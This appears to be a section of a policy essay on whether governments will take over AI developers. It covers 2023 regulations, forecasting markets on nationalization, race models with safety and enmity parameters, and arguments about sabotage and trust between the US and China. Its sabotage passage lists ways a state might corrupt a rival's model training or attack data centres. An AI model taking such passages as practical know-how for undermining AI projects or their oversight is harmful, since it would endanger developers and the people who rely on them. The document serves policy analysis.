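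Sunak held an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to Lawfare, 28 governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no inspectors, limits or penalties. For forecasting takeover, it is mainly useful as a record of what governments were by then willing to say in public.

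At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. At a summit in Paris that month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. The institute is probably the most successful of the 2023 measures, since it survived a change of government and built a technical staff. It also weakens the argument that states cannot hire people who understand AI, although testing a model takes far fewer specialists than building one.

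Britain's choices fit Hogarth's older forecasts better than his newest proposal. Funding research was the most common action on his 2018 list of things a state could do. The government did not adopt the sealed "island" he had imagined for AGI.

### China's rules for chatbots

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies, led by the internet regulator, issued them. Providers had to uphold "core socialist values", use lawfully obtained training data and prevent banned content. A provider whose service could influence public opinion also had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. On 31 August Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public after getting approval.

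These rules were binding, and officials could suspend a service that broke them. The only other 2023 measure with comparable force was the American restriction on chip exports. But the rules covered services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempted companies and institutes that developed AI without offering it to the public there. A laboratory could therefore have trained a far more capable model for its own use without being subject to them. The final version was also milder than the April draft, which would have required all chatbot output to be true and accurate.

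China's 2023 AI rules are still in force in 2026. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In 2023 the Chinese state was controlling what AI told its citizens, and fear of AGI appears to have played little part.

### Tighter limits on chips

The American export controls of October 2022 covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800 in China. These were versions of its restricted chips with slower connections, but they calculated about as fast as the originals in most AI work. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the test for connection speed.

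The main test was now a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, with a limit of 4,800. An A800 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, and Nvidia could no longer sell it to China without a licence. A second test, based on performance relative to chip size, was meant to stop companies from combining many small chips that each fell below the limit. The department also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

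This was the American government's strongest action on AI in 2023, because it cost a large company sales and could lead to criminal penalties. It left American AI developers free to train and release what they liked.

The government has since kept its legal power to control exports but repeatedly changed how it uses it. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, just before companies had to comply. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. An H200 scores about 15,800 under the 2023 formula, more than three times the limit. Yet six months later, the administration used export controls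 to make Anthropic withdraw its best models.

### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The duty covered any company developing a sufficiently large model or showing that it intended to. The company had to report:

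- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were protected
- the results of red-team tests, including whether the model could help people make biological weapons or could copy itself.

Until officials chose a better definition, a model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so no model known at the time met the threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

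Anyone who owned a computing cluster that could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that size would have needed between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At full speed, it would reach the reporting threshold for a model, 10²⁶ operations, in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs usually achieve less than half of the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. Officials who learned of a run only when it began might have had a few weeks before it ended, which is why the duty to report plans mattered.

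Under the order, a company that reported a frightening test result could continue training. The order gave officials information they could have used in a takeover, but no new power to carry one out. It also required the department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on their computers.

In January 2024 the White House announced that developers had to submit their reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring reports every three months, but had not finished it when Biden left office. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back.

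In September 2025, after the order had ended, California passed a law that uses the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers have duties. The largest of these developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The federal government no longer had a general reporting requirement, and in June 2026 it asked companies for voluntary early access to their models.

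### Recorded forecasts of nationalization

The best record of expectations from 2023 itself comes from a workshop held by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023), published on 16 May, reports the results. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, though only five or six answered a typical question. They were asked who would first build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The median forecast gave a for-profit company a 70% chance. A non-profit company, a government project and a nationalized company got roughly 10% each, so the two outcomes in which a state is in charge total about 20%.

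The same people gave a 15% chance that reporting on large training runs would be required by 2026. Biden ordered such reports less than six months later. The group had badly underestimated how quickly a president might act, though no federal reporting requirement remained by the start of 2026. They also gave a 15% chance to limits on computing capacity by 2027. A similar Metaculus question, about American limits before 2026, resolved "No".

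Aldred reports that participants put the chance of American limits on computing by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first and 10% if it did not. To count as a moderate catastrophe, a disaster only had to lead a senior official of a major power to express concern in public.

Older questions on public forecasting sites are harder to use because the available figures are mostly from later years. In October 2021, Metaculus asked whether the research group that develops the first AGI would belong to a nationalized organization (*Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, 2021). Two other Metaculus questions covered a government project and a for-profit corporation. The forecast for a for-profit corporation was 89% in October 2024. The three forecasts add up to more than 100%, partly because different people answered the questions and partly because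 the categories may overlap.

Manifold's play-money market *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* seems to have opened in August 2023. Two later questions, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), concern government control more broadly.

| Forecast | Chance | When |
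|---|---|---|
| First AGI comes from a nationalized organization (Metaculus) | 12% | Around the start of 2025 |
| First AGI comes from a government project (Metaculus) | 10% | Around the start of 2025 |
| State builds or owns the first transformative AI (Aldred) | About 20% | May 2023 |
| A top US laboratory is nationalized by 2030 (Manifold) | 42%, then 65% | Early 2025, then June 2026 |
| US government takes control of OpenAI before 2030 (Manifold) | 21% | Early 2026 |
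| US government takes control of any US AI company before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20% | Mid-2025 or later |

The 65% figure stands out, but only 39 people had taken part, and it dates from the days when Anthropic's models were switched off. The questions also use very different definitions. Under the one about OpenAI, a forced shutdown would count, as would a chief executive regularly giving in to official pressure. Another Manifold question, on the year of the first nationalization, excludes arrangements that merely resemble the government's relations with military contractors, so the project Aschenbrenner predicted might well not count.

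Estimates of how likely a state takeover is depend heavily on what counts as one. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a later workshop whose participants considered a very advanced system called AIR-10. Assuming that someone in the United States would build it first, by 2035, they gave a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would do so. That figure included 14% for a government-led consortium and 9% for a single private contractor, but only 4% for a nationalized company and 3% for a company acting under legal compulsion. Subject experts put the chance of a government-led project at 40%, compared with 28% among forecasters.

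Forecasters have usually treated government leadership of AGI as a serious possibility and formal nationalization as fairly unlikely. Their estimates come from small groups, and none of the questions about control has resolved yet.

### Scoring the three predictions

| Prediction | What it implied for 2023 | What happened | How strongly it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments take over | Closer monitoring, and plans to seize or merge developers if officials thought AGI was near | Reporting duties and testing, with no public plan for a takeover | Very weakly against |
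| Governments do not take over | Inattention, or attention without the will or skill to take control | Close attention within months, and no attempt at ownership | Strongly against inattention, neutral on the rest |
| Governments direct private firms | Binding limits on what firms could release, sell or share | Binding limits on Chinese chatbots and American chips, but mostly promises and reports for American AI developers | Moderately for |

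Government action in 2023 most clearly contradicted the expectation that officials would ignore AI until it was too late. Two days after Biden's order, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that people worried about AI had often assumed humanity would be "asleep at the wheel". He thought substantial regulation was now likely by default and that activists should put more effort into making it good than into making it happen. One commenter admitted having been wrong about how much regulation there would be and how soon.

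These measures may not have happened "by default", because people worried about AI had worked hard for them. Hogarth's appointment is one example. China is a partial test, because such people had much less influence there. It had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and AI-made images and video in January 2023. States evidently do not need to fear extinction to regulate AI, but China's rules suggest that without that fear they regulate different things.

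The direction view matched events better, though not as well as a list of the measures suggests. The American government directed Nvidia in 2023 but only monitored OpenAI, because a company that must report test results still decides what to build, release and share. The Cairo Review treats this kind of monitoring as the first stage of "soft nationalization", followed by official permission for some releases and then by classified work inside the companies. The sequence is plausible, but Trump cancelled the reporting requirement before his administration began to restrict releases, so the first stage did not lead directly to the second.

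Monitoring also fits the takeover view, since it was the first step on Bostrom's path to nationalization. Biden's 2023 order is weak evidence of what the United States intended, because a government could have issued it whether it planned to seize a laboratory in 2028 or only to write safety rules.

### Whether 2023 was too early

People who expect a takeover can reply that the lack of one in 2023 does not contradict their prediction. It was conditional on officials believing that AGI was near, and the models of 2023 made many simple mistakes and could not work alone for long. An account of the Bletchley summit quoted under Barnett's post mentions almost no discussion of AI agents, probably because agents were still poor. Barnett attributed the policies of 2023 to AI's tiny effect on the world at the time, and expected them to become much stricter as that effect grew.

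The reply is mostly right, because inaction in a year when almost nobody expected action is very little evidence against a later takeover. Someone in January 2023 might have put the chance of a takeover before AGI at 50%, and the chance that such a takeover would happen that year at 2%. When the year ended without one, their 50% estimate should have fallen to 0.49 ÷ 0.99, or about 49.5%. If they had used 20% instead of 2%, it should have fallen only to about 44%.

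But the reply also limits the direction view. If AI was too weak in 2023 for governments to consider seizing a developer, their choice of milder measures does not show that they would prefer those measures later. Anyone who uses the reply also needs to say at what point it would no longer be too early, because otherwise it could be used to explain any year without a takeover.

The Cairo Review offers four triggers that could push Washington towards much closer control:

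- a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking or biology
- a major advance that officials learn about too late or cannot check for themselves
- military dependence on the leading models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

It considers Anthropic's Mythos model an early version of the first. If so, the government's response in 2026 is stronger evidence against an early seizure than anything from 2023, because it briefly restricted Mythos and its sister model but left the company's owners and managers in place. However, the administration was worried about hacking and had not publicly concluded that AGI was months away. The Cairo Review also notes that a recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which it interprets as contingency planning. None of the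 American measures of 2023 mentioned nationalization.

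## How the prospect of takeover changed expectations about racing

No government took over an AI developer in 2023, but people who expected a takeover already had to think differently about the race to AGI, because a takeover would change who was racing and what they stood to lose. The prospect could also affect the race earlier, if companies or foreign governments expected a takeover and acted before it happened.

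### What a takeover could do to a race

If a government merged its leading developers, they would no longer compete with one another. A laboratory could spend three more months on testing without losing customers to a domestic rival. Competition from abroad would remain, though, and might grow.

State takeover could easily increase hostility between competitors. The managers of two American companies would hate to lose to each other but would expect to keep their homes and freedom, whereas two nuclear-armed governments might each see defeat as the end of their country's independence. Shulman and Armstrong treated this fear as a reason for state control, but it is also a reason to take more risks.

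The effect of government money is harder to predict. If only the leading country could afford a huge project, its lead might grow and give it time to be careful. If its rival also spent heavily, both might reach AGI sooner without either gaining a safer lead.

A company that expected the state to take over its project next year would have a reason to finish this year, or to hide results that might alarm officials. Both responses would make the race more dangerous. The company might also invest less, because it could not count on keeping the profits, and this would slow the race down.

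There is little evidence about which response is most likely. A former researcher quoted in *America's Superintelligence Project* said that laboratories were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. That is one person's account, and a company might silence its staff to protect trade secrets or its reputation rather than because it feared a takeover.

### Five companies or two states

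The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues helps show when fewer racers would make AI safer. The model does not include governments, so applying it to a state takeover is an interpretation.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ*. A team's score is its capability minus its chosen safety level *s*, and the highest score wins. A team with enmity *e* values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*ne*) or 1, whichever is smaller.

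Safety therefore depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If *µ* = 1 and five companies race with enmity of 0.4, the product is 2 and safety is 0.5. If two governments take over these companies and enmity rises to 1, the product is still 2 and safety is still 0.5, so a disaster is no less likely even though there are three fewer racers.

The result depends on how dangerous the private race was. With ten companies at the same enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster would be 75%, and the takeover would cut it to 50%. With three companies, the chance would be about 17%, and the same takeover would raise it to 50%. People who expected a takeover to calm the race were usually picturing many reckless companies, and their case is weaker with only a few moderately careful ones.

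What the teams know about each other matters too. The paper gives formulas for two other situations, and applying them to the same five companies and two states produces these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Five companies, enmity 0.4 | Two states, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 68% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 60% | 67% |

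When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on *Δ*, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, and its payoff from winning would be roughly the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The average lead is 1/6 among five companies and 1/3 between two states. The leading state takes more risks than the leading company despite having twice the lead, because it faces two and a half times the enmity.

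A takeover might also change what the teams know. If the companies had followed each other's progress closely and the states kept theirs perfectly secret, the race could move from the bottom row of the table to one of the others. It would reach the top row only if the states did not know their own capability either. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were in that position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That assumption is less natural now that developers can measure their progress. Spies could keep the race in the bottom row by revealing the states' progress to each other.

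The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, and suggests joint projects as a way to build trust between nations. A merger across borders might reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them, while a merger within one country reduces the number but may alarm other countries.

The model leaves out several factors that matter for state takeover. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, so the model cannot represent American companies that mildly dislike each other but greatly fear China. No team can attack a rival, steal its work or agree to slow down. The model includes accidents but not the deliberate harm a winner could do with an AI that worked perfectly. It also omits how soon the race ends, which is what extra government money would affect most.

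The model also caps enmity at 1, although some people may prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly accepted at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

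### Governments that could negotiate

In the 2013 Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Brian Tomasik wrote that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" race among a dozen private developers, where coordination might be impossible. Two governments can at least negotiate, and each can enforce an agreement on companies in its territory. The model does not include this reason to prefer a race between states.

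The advantage of a takeover is largest if there are a dozen serious developers. By 2024 Aschenbrenner expected rising costs to leave only two or three. A few companies can also negotiate with each other, though antitrust law may hinder them and they cannot bind a foreign competitor to an agreement.

Tomasik also saw a risk that private developers might "step on the gas pedal" if governments began to take an AI arms race seriously. Governments might then stop the rush by temporarily banning private work. The worst period would therefore come after companies realized that officials were alarmed but before officials could enforce a ban. A government that intended to take control would have some reason to act quickly or give no warning.

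He worried that talking about arms races might start one. If open discussion proved too dangerous, he suggested, people could promote international cooperation without mentioning AI, since there were plenty of other reasons for it. He also pointed out that secrecy between competing teams would stop them from sharing ideas about both capability and safety, so it might slow the race but make the teams less careful. He could not tell which effect would be larger.

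Governments can also influence how many teams enter a race. Economists call a competition an "all-pay contest" if every entrant spends resources but only the winner gets the prize. If AGI were such a contest, only the few strongest teams would find it worth entering. But a team that expects to lose may still enter if there is a second prize, such as revenue from selling what it builds along the way. AI developers have been able to sell chatbots and coding tools since at least 2022.

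This reasoning supports two policies short of a takeover. A tax on AI profits would make winning less valuable and might keep weaker teams out of the race. The government could also promise to buy AGI under conditions that rewarded cooperation and raised the amount of research needed to compete. But a tax on AI companies would do little to restrain a foreign government that wanted AGI for military reasons, and government purchases could accelerate the race if officials rewarded speed, as an American commission proposed in 2024.

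### The commission's proposal of November 2024

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report, which all 12 members had approved. The first of 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Unlike Tomasik, the commissioners thought the government should join and win a race to AGI.

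The proposal was less dramatic than its name suggested. The commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give parts of the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for orders under the Defense Production Act.

Martina and Tong (2024) reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. In an interview with Axios (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the method to the executive branch. He thought it was critical for the United States to be first.

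As written, the proposal called for the government to direct development through money and priority orders, without seizing companies or requiring them to merge. It might therefore have increased hostility abroad without reducing the number of racers at home. If there were still five companies and their enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of disaster in the simplest version of the 2013 model would rise from 50% to about 67%. The executive branch could have avoided some of this by giving all the money to one joint project, but the commission did not ask it to.

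The proposal also assumed that China was racing towards AGI, and critics soon complained that the commission had offered little evidence of this. If Beijing was not directing its developers' AGI research, the United States would have been setting up a state project to beat Chinese companies, and China's leaders might have responded with a state project of their own.

### Sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (who runs an AI safety organization), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that a state's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by rivals, who would feel threatened because the state could dominate them if it kept control of its AI, and the AI might kill everyone if the state lost control.

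Hendrycks and colleagues called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would probably start with spying. It could then blackmail an employee into damaging the model, or corrupt the training process so that the finished AI performed badly. If this failed, it might openly launch cyberattacks on the project's cooling systems or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Building the data centre deep underground would help protect it, but construction could take three to five times as long, and the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

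They described the commission's plan as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and top researchers and easy for satellites to find. The commission had not proposed a compound, so this criticism applies better to a full government project than to a set of contracts. Several companies with data centres in different states would be harder to disable than one site. A rival would also find it harder to tell which data centres were training a dangerous model and which were running models for customers.

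Government ownership is not itself the threat to rivals. A private company on the verge of superintelligence might alarm Beijing as much as a government project would, especially if Chinese officials assumed that Washington would take the company over before it succeeded. But a public declaration that the government means to win would remove any doubt about its intentions and give rivals more time to prepare.

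The prediction of sabotage has mixed historical support. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. It also did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s, when it had the only atomic bombs. Those decisions show that even a serious threat does not always lead to an attack, though a state that believed its rival was months from permanent dominance might take greater risks.

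*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* questions how long such a standoff would last. Security would have to be good enough to keep AI away from terrorists but poor enough for foreign spies to watch progress and interfere. The standoff might also break down if developers no longer needed many thousands of chips, because rivals would then struggle to find the projects they wanted to stop.

The same work compares an American national project with continued private development under light regulation. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. In its ratings, a national project would reduce the risk of misuse by terrorists and others from high to low, but raise the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime from medium to high. These ratings are judgements by people who favour an international halt. On this account, a takeover would end the race between companies without making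 the AI any easier to control.

*America's Superintelligence Project* draws a different conclusion from the danger of spying and sabotage, arguing that the United States has no secure lead to lose because China has almost certainly penetrated the private laboratories already. China could wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy its work, sabotage the company and finish first. The paper proposes a secure project that would disrupt its rivals' work while protecting its own. If the claim about spying is right, leaving AGI to companies would not avoid an arms race. But a project that set out to sabotage Chinese developers would give China a strong reason to strike back, and it would probably be most exposed during the years it takes to build secure data centres.

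### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman, whose paper came out a month after the commission's report, presented the problem of espionage as a trap. If China could steal the project's work, it would keep pace and the United States would gain little. If it could not, it might attack before the project finished. They saw only three ways to escape a serious risk of war:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has no need to race.
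- The project stays secret, which its size, electricity use and supply chain make unlikely.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself, which requires the race to be very close.

The last of these undermines a common argument for a national project, that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. In the 2013 model, too, a leader that faces a known rival can be careful only in proportion to its lead. With enmity of 1, it would need a lead of 1, the whole range of capability in the example, to take every precaution. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead anywhere near that size would invite an attack.

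They also disagreed with people who saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They called it a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With those numbers, a state needs little trust in the other to prefer holding back. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. But this result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back, and if it were above 10, the situation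 would become a prisoner's dilemma.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much winning would be worth. Katzke and Futerman value it little because the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy. An official who thinks American engineers can solve the control problem, and that American institutions would survive, will value it much more.

Fear of catastrophe may also discourage racing less than one would expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it. Each player then counts the same harm whether it moves early or waits, so the harm cancels out of the decision. Players may race even when they expect a bad result on average, because waiting could leave the whole prize to someone else. The paper calls this situation the "suicide region".

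In such a race, warning officials that AGI might kill everyone would not be enough to stop them. Requiring the winner to share its gains could work better, and the paper finds that the suicide region would disappear if the share were large enough. A government could impose this on companies in its own country through taxes or public ownership, but making another great power share would be much harder. A takeover could therefore remove the reason for domestic companies to race each other without removing the reason for great powers to do so.

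### Later uses of the race

By 2026, people were also citing the prospect of a race with China as a reason to leave companies alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a Trump administration determined to remove regulatory barriers so that the United States could win. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing the country's rivals. The commission had wanted Congress to organize and pay for the race, but an executive who accepts the same rivalry can ask mainly for fewer rules. An official could agree with the commission about China and still conclude that a takeover would slow the United States down.

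Rendall and colleagues reject racing altogether. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid giving it a reason to start. They also see a danger in secrecy that is not in the 2013 model. In that model, teams are more careful when they don't know anyone's capability. A classified project could have the same effect on a government's engineers, but it could also make its generals more likely to miscalculate. Governments cannot count AI systems as they count missiles, and two of them might go to war because each believed it was ahead.
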